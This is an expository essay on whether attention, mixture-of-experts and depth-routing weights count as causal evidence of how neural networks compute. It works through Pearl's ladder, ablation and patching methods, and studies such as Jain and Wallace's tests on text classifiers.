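# Are Visible Routing Weights Evidence of How a Neural Network Works?

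## What routing weights are, and what a claim about mechanism says

A routing weight is a number that a neural network computes for each input to set how much one source contributes at one point in the calculation. The source may be a word in the text, one of several subnetworks, or the output of an earlier stage of the same network. Most numbers inside a neural network mean nothing to a person reading them. Routing weights look easier to interpret because they are usually positive fractions that add up to one, each belongs to a named source, and a few lines of code can turn them into a coloured chart. Some researchers have used such charts to explain what networks do, and others have disputed their explanations.

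*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) prints a hostile film review that a network scored at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The review contains the words "what a waste of time", and a heatmap that shades each word by its weight draws the eye to "waste". Readers can easily conclude that the word with the largest weight decided the verdict. People still make this inference. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026), for example, uses attention weights to identify the words a classifier of game reviews emphasises, among them "stunning" and "crashes". But the weight is a number and the conclusion is about a cause, so how well one supports the other depends on what the weight multiplies.

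### The three kinds of routing weight

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum for each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

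All three kinds of routing weight use the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that sum to one. It raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention weights come first, since the film-review heatmap shows a set of them. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For token $i$, one head computes

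$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$. The head computes the query $q_i$ from $x_i$ and the key $k_j$ from $x_j$, and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. The head first turns each token's vector into a value vector, $W_V x_j$. It then multiplies each value vector by its routing weight $A_{ij}$ and adds the results. Finally, the output projection $W_O$ converts the sum into a vector that the head can add to the residual stream of token $i$.

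Token $j$ therefore contributes $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, and the routing weight $A_{ij}$ is only one factor in that product. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head takes information from is separable from what it takes and how it writes the result. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the attention map "already legible" because anyone can plot it, and calls the value half opaque because a single number in a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

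The film-review classifier is an older, simpler kind of model. A recurrent network reads the review in both directions and produces one vector per word, the attention mechanism uses its weights to average these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a score. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that such classifiers have a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. Even in the simpler model, each weight applies to a vector rather than a word, and the vector at "waste" already contains some information about the words around it.

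The second kind of weight belongs to the mixture of experts, or MoE. An MoE layer holds many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, write it as

$$r = W^g h, \qquad g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{j' \in \mathcal{E}} e^{r_{j'}}}, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} g_j\, f_j(h),$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $r$ holds the router's score for each expert, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and $f_j$ is the calculation that expert $j$ performs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their main model, each of the 48 layers has 128 experts and a token passes through eight. The other 120 do not run at all. An MoE router thus settles two things, which experts run and how much each of them counts.

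Not every MoE model computes its weights this way. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) uses a formula that applies the softmax to all the experts and then keeps the top $k$, so the remaining weights need not sum to one. If four experts have router scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the top two run, the first convention gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while the second gives them 0.61 and 0.22. Anyone comparing weights across models has to know which convention each model follows. Some models also have shared experts that process every token (DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two), and a chart of the router's choices doesn't include them.

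Depth routing, the newest of the three, concerns the residual stream itself. Write $v_0$ for a token's embedding and $v_i$ for the output of layer $i$. In an ordinary transformer the input to layer $l$ is the plain sum $v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{l-1}$, in which every earlier output has a weight of exactly one. Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaces that fixed sum with

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\bigl(w_l \cdot \operatorname{RMSNorm}(v_i)\bigr).$$

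RMSNorm rescales each vector to a common size, so a layer doesn't get more weight just because its outputs are large. The vector $w_l$ is a learned parameter of layer $l$ and is the same for every input, but the weights vary from token to token because the layer outputs do. Block Attention Residuals, a version that needs fewer computing resources, adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and places the weights on the block sums. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, writes the formula with weights on earlier running states instead of separate outputs. This changes how to interpret a weight, because a running state already includes contributions from the layers before it, while a single layer's output is only what that layer added.

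One network can have all three kinds of routing weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model with attention, experts and Block Attention Residuals. A researcher could print one token's weights over other tokens, over experts and over depth.

### Observation and intervention

A routing summary describes weights that a network computed while nobody interfered with it. An example is "Over a thousand reviews, the network placed 40 per cent of its attention on adjectives." A summary can cover a single input, an average over many inputs (the routing mass of a source), or the share of tokens that a router sends to a given expert. Engmann and colleagues distinguish an expert's weight on the current token from its average over a whole body of text, since an expert with a low average may still have a high weight on that token.

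Now suppose the same person writes, "If the network could place no attention on adjectives, it would call more of these reviews positive." This is an interventional claim, a claim about what would happen if the network were changed. Heatmaps of the unchanged network don't show that, however many there are. "The word 'waste' decided the verdict" is also an interventional claim, even though it isn't phrased as a conditional, because anyone who asserts it presumably expects the verdict to change once the network can no longer use the word.

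The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder, and the two sentences about adjectives belong on its first two rungs. The first rung is association, or seeing, which covers questions such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. The second is intervention, or doing, which covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Both examples come from *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models. They reduce these rungs to "Does A correlate with B?" and "Does changing A change B?", and hold that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

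This is because A and B can have a common cause. In the film review, the recurrent network may encode a hostile tone before attention is applied. That tone could raise the score of "waste" and also push the verdict towards negative through the vectors of all the other words. The large weight and the negative verdict would then appear together in many reviews, even if the weight had little effect on the verdict. Collecting more heatmaps would not distinguish this from a case where the weight had a large effect, because the heatmaps would look the same in both cases. Changing the weight would, because the effect on the verdict should differ.

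Pearl's third rung, the counterfactual, concerns one particular case, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about unobserved interventions largely unverifiable. For a trained network, the practical approach is usually to run the intervention and observe the result.

Researchers commonly measure the effect of an intervention as the change in log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct answer. The unit is the nat. A drop of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7, for instance from 0.50 to 0.18, and a drop of 0.1 nat reduces it by about a tenth. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Some papers report the loss instead, which for a single token is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so a rise of 1 nat in loss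 is equivalent to a drop of 1 nat in log-probability.

### Ablation, patching and mask-and-renormalise

In an ablation, researchers remove a component and measure how the network's output changes. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. Because an exact zero may never have occurred at that point during training, researchers sometimes substitute the component's average output over many inputs, which is called mean-ablation.

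Even in the simple version, the zero has to go in the right place. A transformer normally joins the outputs of all heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the heads' outputs together, so a single head can be removed. Its output has to be zeroed before the multiplication. Huang (2026) explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that afterwards each number in the layer's output can contain contributions from every head, so zeroing a head-sized stretch of them removes part of every head's contribution. Removing an expert is easier. Engmann and colleagues replace one active expert's output with zero at one token and measure the change in loss.

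Patching replaces an internal value with one recorded on another input or another run, then lets the rest of the computation continue. For example, a researcher can record a head's output on one prompt and insert it while the model processes a second prompt that differs by a single word. If the model's answer moves towards its answer to the first prompt, that change came through the head. Ablation shows what the model loses without a component, while patching can also show what information the component was carrying.

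Mask-and-renormalise acts on the routing weights themselves. The researcher sets the weights of some sources to zero and rescales the others so that they again sum to one. With $m_s = 0$ for a masked source and $m_s = 1$ for the rest, Javadov gives the new weights as

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\, \alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\, \alpha_{s'}}.$$

If three sources have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first and renormalising raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Zeroing the first source's contribution without rescaling leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. The next layer therefore receives different vectors under the two procedures, and that alone can make their results differ. According to Javadov, mask-and-renormalise tests how far the model relies on a route. It does not erase information from the network, and the remaining sources may carry some of the same content.

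### The ladder of claims

Pearl's rungs are too coarse to sort claims about a head or an expert, because much disagreement falls within the second rung. Huang uses a finer ladder with five steps: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The differences can be illustrated with a model that receives "river stone apple cloud. river stone apple" and should continue with "cloud". At the final "apple", one attention head, H, puts most of its weight on the earlier "cloud".

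| Claim | The claim made about head H |
|---|---|
| Correlation | When H puts more weight on the earlier "cloud", the model more often answers "cloud". |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can tell from H's output which word should come next. |
| Intervention effect | Ablating H lowers the log-probability of "cloud". |
| Specific causal contribution | Ablating H harms copying far more than it harms, say, arithmetic, and the gap is wider than for other heads. |
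| Mechanistic role | H finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. |

A routing summary such as "H puts most of its weight on the earlier 'cloud'" falls below even the first step, because it does not mention the model's answer. Decodability ranks above correlation here, but both are associations on Pearl's ladder, because the classifier, usually called a probe, takes a copy of H's output and changes nothing. The model may not use the information the probe finds. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, that shows refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.

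The third step requires an intervention, and the fourth also requires comparisons. Damage to almost any part of a network can lower its scores a little, so a drop on the copying task isn't enough to show whether H helps with copying specifically or removing it disrupts the model in general.

The word "mechanism" properly refers to the fifth step. Joshi and colleagues recall that mechanistic explanation originally meant an account of how causes produce their effects. For H, such an account has to cover what the head takes in, what it does with that input, and how the result affects the rest of the model. Huang lists activation patching, analysis of how a head's behaviour depends on the input, and directional interventions as the kind of further evidence it would need. Such tests could refute the table's account of H, which predicts that H will contribute little to the answer when no word in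 the prompt repeats. It also predicts that if a researcher records H's output on a prompt with "lamp" in place of "cloud" and patches it into the original run, the probability of "lamp" will rise.

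## The view that visible weights can be read as explanations

Patching and ablation need extra runs of a model, while its routing weights can be read as soon as it produces an answer. Some researchers treat those weights as an explanation in their own right, though usually a partial one. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) do so in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, for a network that predicts which laws apply to a court case. Jain and Wallace had objected that very different attention weights can produce almost the same prediction. Pawar and colleagues side with a reply by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, who argued that attention weights can provide one explanation among several possible ones.

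### The weight as part of the calculation

The main argument for this view is that the model multiplies by its attention weights to compute its answer, whereas a probe only reads a copy of the model's internal state. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, apply this argument to models that answer questions about images. The contribution of an image region, such as a red car, to an attention head's output is the sum of its tokens' vectors, each multiplied by the weight on that token. If the vectors stay the same, doubling the weights on the car doubles this sum, and setting them to zero makes it zero. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an input would change the output. If we ignore how that change affects the weights, the gradient that reaches an image token through a head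 is also proportional to the weight on that token.

Strictly speaking, the softmax never produces a zero, because $e$ to any power is positive. An attention weight can be tiny, but it is zero only if a mask makes it zero. The argument is stronger for experts, because most of them do not run for a given token. The router's selections therefore show, without an experiment, that the unselected experts added nothing to that token's vector in that layer.

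The restriction to one layer matters because information can take other routes through the network. Suppose a head in layer 20 gives almost no weight to the word "Paris". A head in layer 5 may already have copied information about Paris to the full stop at the end of the sentence, and the later head may give most of its weight to the full stop. An expert that did not run for the current token may also have run for an earlier one, and a later attention layer can carry the result to the current token. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the attention path, and that residual connections and the layers between attention layers can carry information independently.

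A weight near zero rules out a sizeable contribution from a source through one path in one layer, but it doesn't show that the answer would have been the same without that source. A large weight shows only that the source had a large share in one weighted sum, which later layers may barely use.

### From word alignments to court cases

Attention got its reputation as an explanation from machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a network that translated English into French and computed, for each French word, a set of weights over the English words. They plotted the weights as a grid and read it as an alignment, a record of which English words each French word translates. Most of the weight lay near the diagonal, because the two languages often share a word order, but it lay off the diagonal where the word order differs. When the network translated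 "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell mainly on "Area".

Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid, whereas nobody has a correct shading of a film review to check against. But the check compares the weights with English and French, not with what the network did. The vector at "Area", like the one at "waste" in the film review, held information about the neighbouring words too, so a correct alignment doesn't show which information in the vector produced "zone".

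In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) trained text classifiers and question-answering models, then tested whether the internal vectors given higher attention weights had more mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each text, they ranked the vectors by attention weight. They then pooled the vectors of equal rank across texts and estimated each rank's mutual information with the output.

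With the additive attention that Bahdanau and his colleagues introduced, the weights usually ranked the vectors in much the same order as their mutual information with the model's output did, provided that the vectors came from a recurrent network reading in both directions. A simplified form of the dot-product attention that transformers use did less well, and the rankings stopped agreeing when the weights were nearly equal. Even the good result is only on the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, because mutual information measures association.

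Pawar and colleagues went further and removed the text that their system highlights. Their network separately turns each sentence of a case into a vector. Each statute has its own three attention heads. Each head compares the statute's text with every sentence and uses the resulting weights to average the sentence vectors. A classifier then uses these averages to decide whether the statute applies. The system's explanation is the sentence with the largest weight in each head, so at most three sentences. In one case, for the section of the Indian Penal Code on theft from a building, it picked a sentence about the complainant finding a storeroom open and machinery missing.

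The warning about other paths hardly applies here, because the sentences reach the classifier only through these averages. (Jain and Wallace, too, found that attention weights behave better in simple averaging networks than in recurrent ones.) One can even work out what removing a sentence does. Let a head give the sentence vector $x$ the weight $\alpha$, and let $r$ be the average of the other sentences once their weights again sum to one. With the sentence, the head's output is $c = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)r$. Without it, the output is $r$, so the change is

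$$r - c = \alpha\,(r - x).$$

Removing a sentence with a small weight causes a small change, but removing one with a large weight causes a large change only if the rest of the case differs from the removed sentence.

The results are consistent with this. Removing the explanation sentences made the network drop 43.0 per cent of its 59,087 predictions on Indian cases. It dropped only 12.2 per cent of its 1,657 predictions on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and Pawar and colleagues suspect this was because the descriptions were longer and repetitive. When given only the explanation sentences, the network repeated its original prediction 70.9 per cent of the time for the Indian cases and 90.2 per cent for the European ones.

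Indian cases in the test set average 57 sentences, so it is striking that three or fewer were so often enough. But Pawar and colleagues report no matched control with randomly chosen sentences, and without one it is hard to say how much of this result is due to the attention weights. Three random sentences from a long complaint about police violence might also lead the network to predict the article on torture.

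### Predicting an ablation from attention weights

If attention weights contain information about causes, they should help predict what an ablation will do. Kang and colleagues tested this. They regard individual attention weights as unreliable explanations, but they hypothesize that the pattern across all the heads contains enough information to estimate the effect of hiding part of an image.

They worked with four vision-language models that write out long chains of reasoning, for example when solving a geometry problem from a diagram. They used features from a separate vision model, DINOv3, to divide each image into regions, typically between 16 and 128, that roughly follow objects and blocks of text. To ablate a region, the researchers set the attention scores on its tokens to minus infinity in every head of every layer, which has the same effect on the weights as mask-and-renormalise.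 They then measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a reasoning step the model had already written.

Once fitted, their estimator predicts this drop without any ablation. For each region and reasoning step, it takes the average attention weight in every head, giving 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. To find the coefficients, Kang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, masking a random combination of regions each time. They then chose the coefficients that made the estimates correlate as closely as possible with the measured drops.

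The table gives average results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A better method ranks the regions in an order closer to that of their measured effects, and masking its top five regions lowers the log-probability more.

| How the method scores a region | Rank correlation with measured effects | Drop after masking the top five regions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Raw attention, averaged over all heads | 0.40 | 0.29 |
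| Attention times the length of the value vector | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.72 | 1.00 |

On the other three models, the learned combination reached 0.70 and raw attention 0.40 or 0.41. Random scores should have a rank correlation near zero, but they reach about 0.3, so the measure seems to reflect something besides picking the right regions, and the 0.40 for raw attention is weaker than it looks. The learned estimates also accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. Replacing the weighted sum with a much larger neural network raised this only to 67 per cent.

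Raw attention counts every head equally, whereas the estimator has a separate coefficient for each. The learned step therefore adds knowledge of which heads' weights are associated with an effect, drawn from some 64,000 ablated runs. The result is good evidence that attention weights can stand in for ablations once they have been calibrated against ablations. It is much weaker evidence for reading a new model's heatmap without calibration, particularly as each model needs its own estimator. However, the method in the table's third row needed no ablations. Kang and colleagues describe it as multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to, which agrees with the arithmetical argument that the value vector matters as well as the weight.

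Calibration on one kind of image also carries over only partly to other kinds. An estimator trained only on mathematics problems scored 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.74 for one trained on a mixture of tasks. On radiology images, which were not in the training data, the estimator still scored 0.67, compared with 0.41 for raw attention.

The choice of ablation probably helped the estimator. Masking attention cuts the same paths that the estimator's inputs describe, and it leaves in place whatever the image encoder had already passed from the masked region to its neighbours. Blurring the region in the picture might give different effects. The estimator also learned only from examples the model had answered correctly. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, predicted effects matched measured effects less well about a fifth of the way through. Those are the cases in which a user would most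 want to know which parts of the image the model relied on.

### Describing why tokens reach an expert

The case for reading expert weights as explanations depends on whether anyone can say in plain words what the router responds to. The developers of Mixtral, an MoE model, saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it. Researchers have since found clearer patterns. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same texts in several languages through MoE models. The routing depended on the language in the early and late layers, but in the middle layers texts with the same meaning took similar routes whatever their language.

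*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes individual experts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. For each expert, *RouterInterp* selects the 45 features that most affect whether the router chooses it, using gradients to approximate the effect of ablating each one. It then collects passages in which a feature was active, some where the token went to the expert and some where it went elsewhere. A language model uses these contrasts to write a description of the expert. A second language model receives the description and new passages, and predicts which passages contain tokens that went to the expert.

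Lasy and colleagues score these answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of chosen passages that were right) with recall (the share of right passages that were chosen). Fifteen per cent of the passages were right, so a judge who always answered yes would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, RouterInterp scored 0.49, about 65 per cent better than the 0.30 scored by a simple list of the tokens that most often reach each expert. It may be fairer to compare RouterInterp with descriptions that a language model wrote without the autoencoder's features, the best of which scored 0.42. On the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, RouterInterp scored 0.60.

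These descriptions are a clear improvement on token lists, but they are still rough. On gpt-oss-20b their average precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages that matched a description had not gone to the expert. The descriptions also cover more subjects than a name like "the medical expert" would suggest. Lasy and colleagues sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning and looked at the 20 that best predicted each expert in one layer. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were a random assortment. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

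Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, trace routing back to the earlier parts of the network that produced the router's input. Such a decomposition is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If $h = v_0 + v_1 + v_2 + \dots$, and $w_j$ is the row of the router's matrix that belongs to expert $j$, then the expert's score is

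$$r_j = w_j \cdot h = w_j \cdot v_0 + w_j \cdot v_1 + w_j \cdot v_2 + \dots,$$

leaving aside the rescaling that usually precedes the router. A score of 3.0 might consist of 1.9 from an earlier MoE layer, 0.8 from an attention layer and 0.3 from the token's embedding. In four language models, Li and colleagues found that MoE layers usually contribute more than attention layers to later routing decisions, and that some components influence the routing in many of the layers after them. These contributions are exact shares of a score, but removing one need not change the choice of expert. If the attention layer's 0.8 disappeared, expert $j$ would still run unless a rival's score lay between 2.2 and 3.0.

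The main objection to all this work is that explaining why a token reached an expert is different from explaining what the expert then did to the output. A decomposition in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) makes the difference exact. It splits the token's vector into two perpendicular parts,

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W^g h_{\text{blind}} = 0,$$

so that the router's scores depend only on $h_{\text{vis}}$. The expert, however, processes both parts. Two tokens with the same visible part and different blind parts would go to the same experts with the same weights, and the experts could still return very different vectors. Even a description that predicted routing without a single error could not distinguish the two cases.

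A defender of this view can reply that tokens may reach the same expert because they need the same processing. If so, knowing which tokens an expert receives would also reveal something about its job. Lasy and colleagues find this idea promising but leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the operation they need. *The Expert Strikes Back* favours operations, presenting experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Unlike a list of topics, that description implies something about the output, namely that the model would leave more brackets open without the expert. A record of which tokens the expert received cannot confirm this, so researchers have to test it by removing the expert or sending its tokens down another path.

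## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions

The dispute over reading routing weights as explanations dates from 2019, when two pairs of researchers independently tested the attention weights of recurrent text classifiers. Jain and Wallace examined whether the weights show which words a prediction depended on. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered. The two pairs concluded that the weights do not reliably show either. People now cite both papers in discussions of transformers, which neither pair tested.

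Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights give a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what produced the prediction, whether or not it looks convincing. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful in this sense, the words with the largest weights should also rank as important by other measures, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. They checked both on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital records, questions about a text and pairs of sentences in which one may contradict the other.

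### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace used two other measures. For the gradient, they kept the attention weights fixed and calculated how much a tiny change to each word's input would change the output. For leave-one-out, they deleted one word at a time, reran the network and recorded how much the prediction changed. Leave-one-out is an ablation of the input, so comparing its results with the attention weights tests fairly directly whether the weights predict the result of an intervention.

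Each measure puts the words of a text in an order, and Kendall's $\tau$ expresses how well two orders agree. Take every pair of words, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both orders rank the same way and $D$ the number they rank in opposite ways. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The value of $\tau$ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two orders agree on about 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

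In most of the experiments, the part of the network before attention (the encoder) was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained networks whose encoder processes each word separately, so that attention averages vectors that each depend on only one word. The table gives the mean $\tau$ for some of the tasks, with a range where the mean differed between the possible answers.

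| Task | Weights and gradient, BiLSTM | Weights and gradient, averaging network | Weights and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

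Across all the tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging networks. On text classification, the averaging networks had higher correlations while predicting about as well as the BiLSTM networks. On question answering they predicted markedly worse, so the comparison is less informative there.

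Jain and Wallace admit that any threshold for a low correlation is subjective, and that neither the gradient nor leave-one-out gives the true importance of each word. But on nearly every task those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with the weights, by more than 0.2 on average. Kendall's $\tau$ could also be low because a long text contains many words that hardly matter, and their more or less arbitrary order counts in $C$ and $D$ as much as the order of the important ones. But this should also lower $\tau$ for the averaging networks, and it didn't. Jain and Wallace leave open that the weights might agree well with other measures on the top few words, which are the ones a person looks at in a heatmap.

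### Weight on a position and weight on a word

The gap between the two kinds of network is the most informative result in the table because it suggests a cause. The heatmap shows each weight on a single word, but the weight applies to a vector that the BiLSTM computed from the whole text.

A made-up example shows how much can get lost. Suppose that a text has three words, "what", "waste" and "time", and that the encoder simply mixes them in fixed proportions. (A real encoder does something more complicated.)

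| Vector at position | Share from "what" | Share from "waste" | Share from "time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "waste" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "time" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the share of the word "waste" in the final average is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. If the weights change to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the colour on "waste" in the heatmap almost disappears, since its weight has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, but the word's share in the average falls only to 0.42.

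Jain and Wallace suggest this explanation for their weak correlations. Gradients and leave-one-out tests measure the importance of words, while attention weights are assigned to positions. In the averaging networks, each position's vector contains only its own word, so the importance of a word is nearly the same as the importance of its position.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether the prediction depends on how the weights are distributed by changing the weights while keeping the encoder's vectors fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words at random a hundred times and recorded the median change in the output. The median change was 0.006 for the hostile film review, which the network had originally scored at 0.01. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some in which a single word had held most of the weight.

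They then searched on purpose for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone, which they call adversarial attention. If $\alpha$ stands for the original weights and $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ for the resulting prediction, the search looks for new weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that

$$\text{maximise } \operatorname{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le \varepsilon.$$

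JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a distance between two sets of fractions. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they do not overlap. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the change is summed over many possible answers. The search often found weights whose distance from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to other words, notably "was", and the score stayed at 0.01.

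The arithmetic of these classifiers makes the result less mysterious. The last layer of a yes-or-no classifier multiplies the averaged vector by a fixed vector $\theta$ and squeezes the result into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Because the average is a sum, each position has its own score $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the encoder's vector there, and

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\Bigr)$$

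apart from a constant. Suppose three positions have scores of −5.0, −4.6 and −4.2. Weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 give a sum of −4.6 and a prediction of 0.01. Weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 give exactly the same sum, although the JSD between the two sets is 0.38. A review of two hundred words has two hundred weights to adjust and one sum to preserve, so some alternative nearly always exists. The tolerance helps as well. At a prediction of 0.01, anything up to 0.02 passes, and every sum below about −3.9 achieves that.

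How much the weights can change without changing the prediction much depends on the scores. If the encoder has spread a hostile tone over the whole review, all the scores are strongly negative and any weights give nearly the same prediction. The one clear exception in Jain and Wallace's experiments fits this account. When the network predicted from a hospital record that the patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telling words decide these cases. For example, if one phrase in a record scores 8 and everything else scores −3, the prediction is 0.99 with a weight of 0.7 on the phrase, but 0.57 with a weight of 0.3. In a record with no such phrase, where every position scores −3 or less, the prediction stays below 0.05 whatever the weights are.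 This is consistent with Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights mattered little for patients whom the network judged not to have diabetes.

### What another weighting proves

The argument from alternative weightings relies on two heatmaps that go with the same verdict, one emphasizing "waste" and the other "was". If the first shows that the verdict was due to "waste", then by the same reasoning the second shows that it was due to "was". Jain and Wallace hold that the two words cannot both be responsible, and that the heatmap therefore doesn't explain the prediction.

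It is beyond dispute that the prediction does not determine the weights, so nobody can infer from the verdict that one heatmap is its only possible explanation. The interventional claim that the network would have reached a different verdict if it had put its attention elsewhere is also false for at least one alternative weighting. For this review, the shuffling result is more damaging than the search result. The search shows that *some* very different weighting preserves the score, which is unsurprising given the arithmetic above. The shuffles show that a typical rearrangement preserves it, so the particular pattern in the heatmap had very little effect on the score.

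The network computed its answer with the original weights, so they may have contributed to the prediction even if different weights would have produced nearly the same output. In one of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. They found different weights that changed the output by only 0.003. The word "garden" occurs twice, and a network could get the right answer from either occurrence. If the answer stays the same when somebody moves the weight from one occurrence to the other, the network may still have used the occurrence that originally had the weight in the unmodified run.

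Jain and Wallace's experiment also does not show that the word "waste" was unimportant. They changed the weights but not the vectors, so if the encoder had copied information about "waste" to the position of "was", that information may have reached the last layer under both weightings. The argument that the two words cannot both be responsible would then fail, because it treats positions as words, which is the mistake it was meant to expose. Moving the weight tests the importance of the weight, but the importance of the word could be tested by deleting "waste" from the review.

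The network may also be unable to produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might assign them a very low likelihood, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a fair test has to take all parts of the model into account. Jain and Wallace also concede that a text may have several adequate explanations, of which the heatmap gives one. The remaining conclusion is narrower than the title *Attention is not Explanation*, but still useful. A heatmap from a recurrent classifier is not sufficient grounds for saying that the highlighted words caused the prediction.

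### Removing the largest weight

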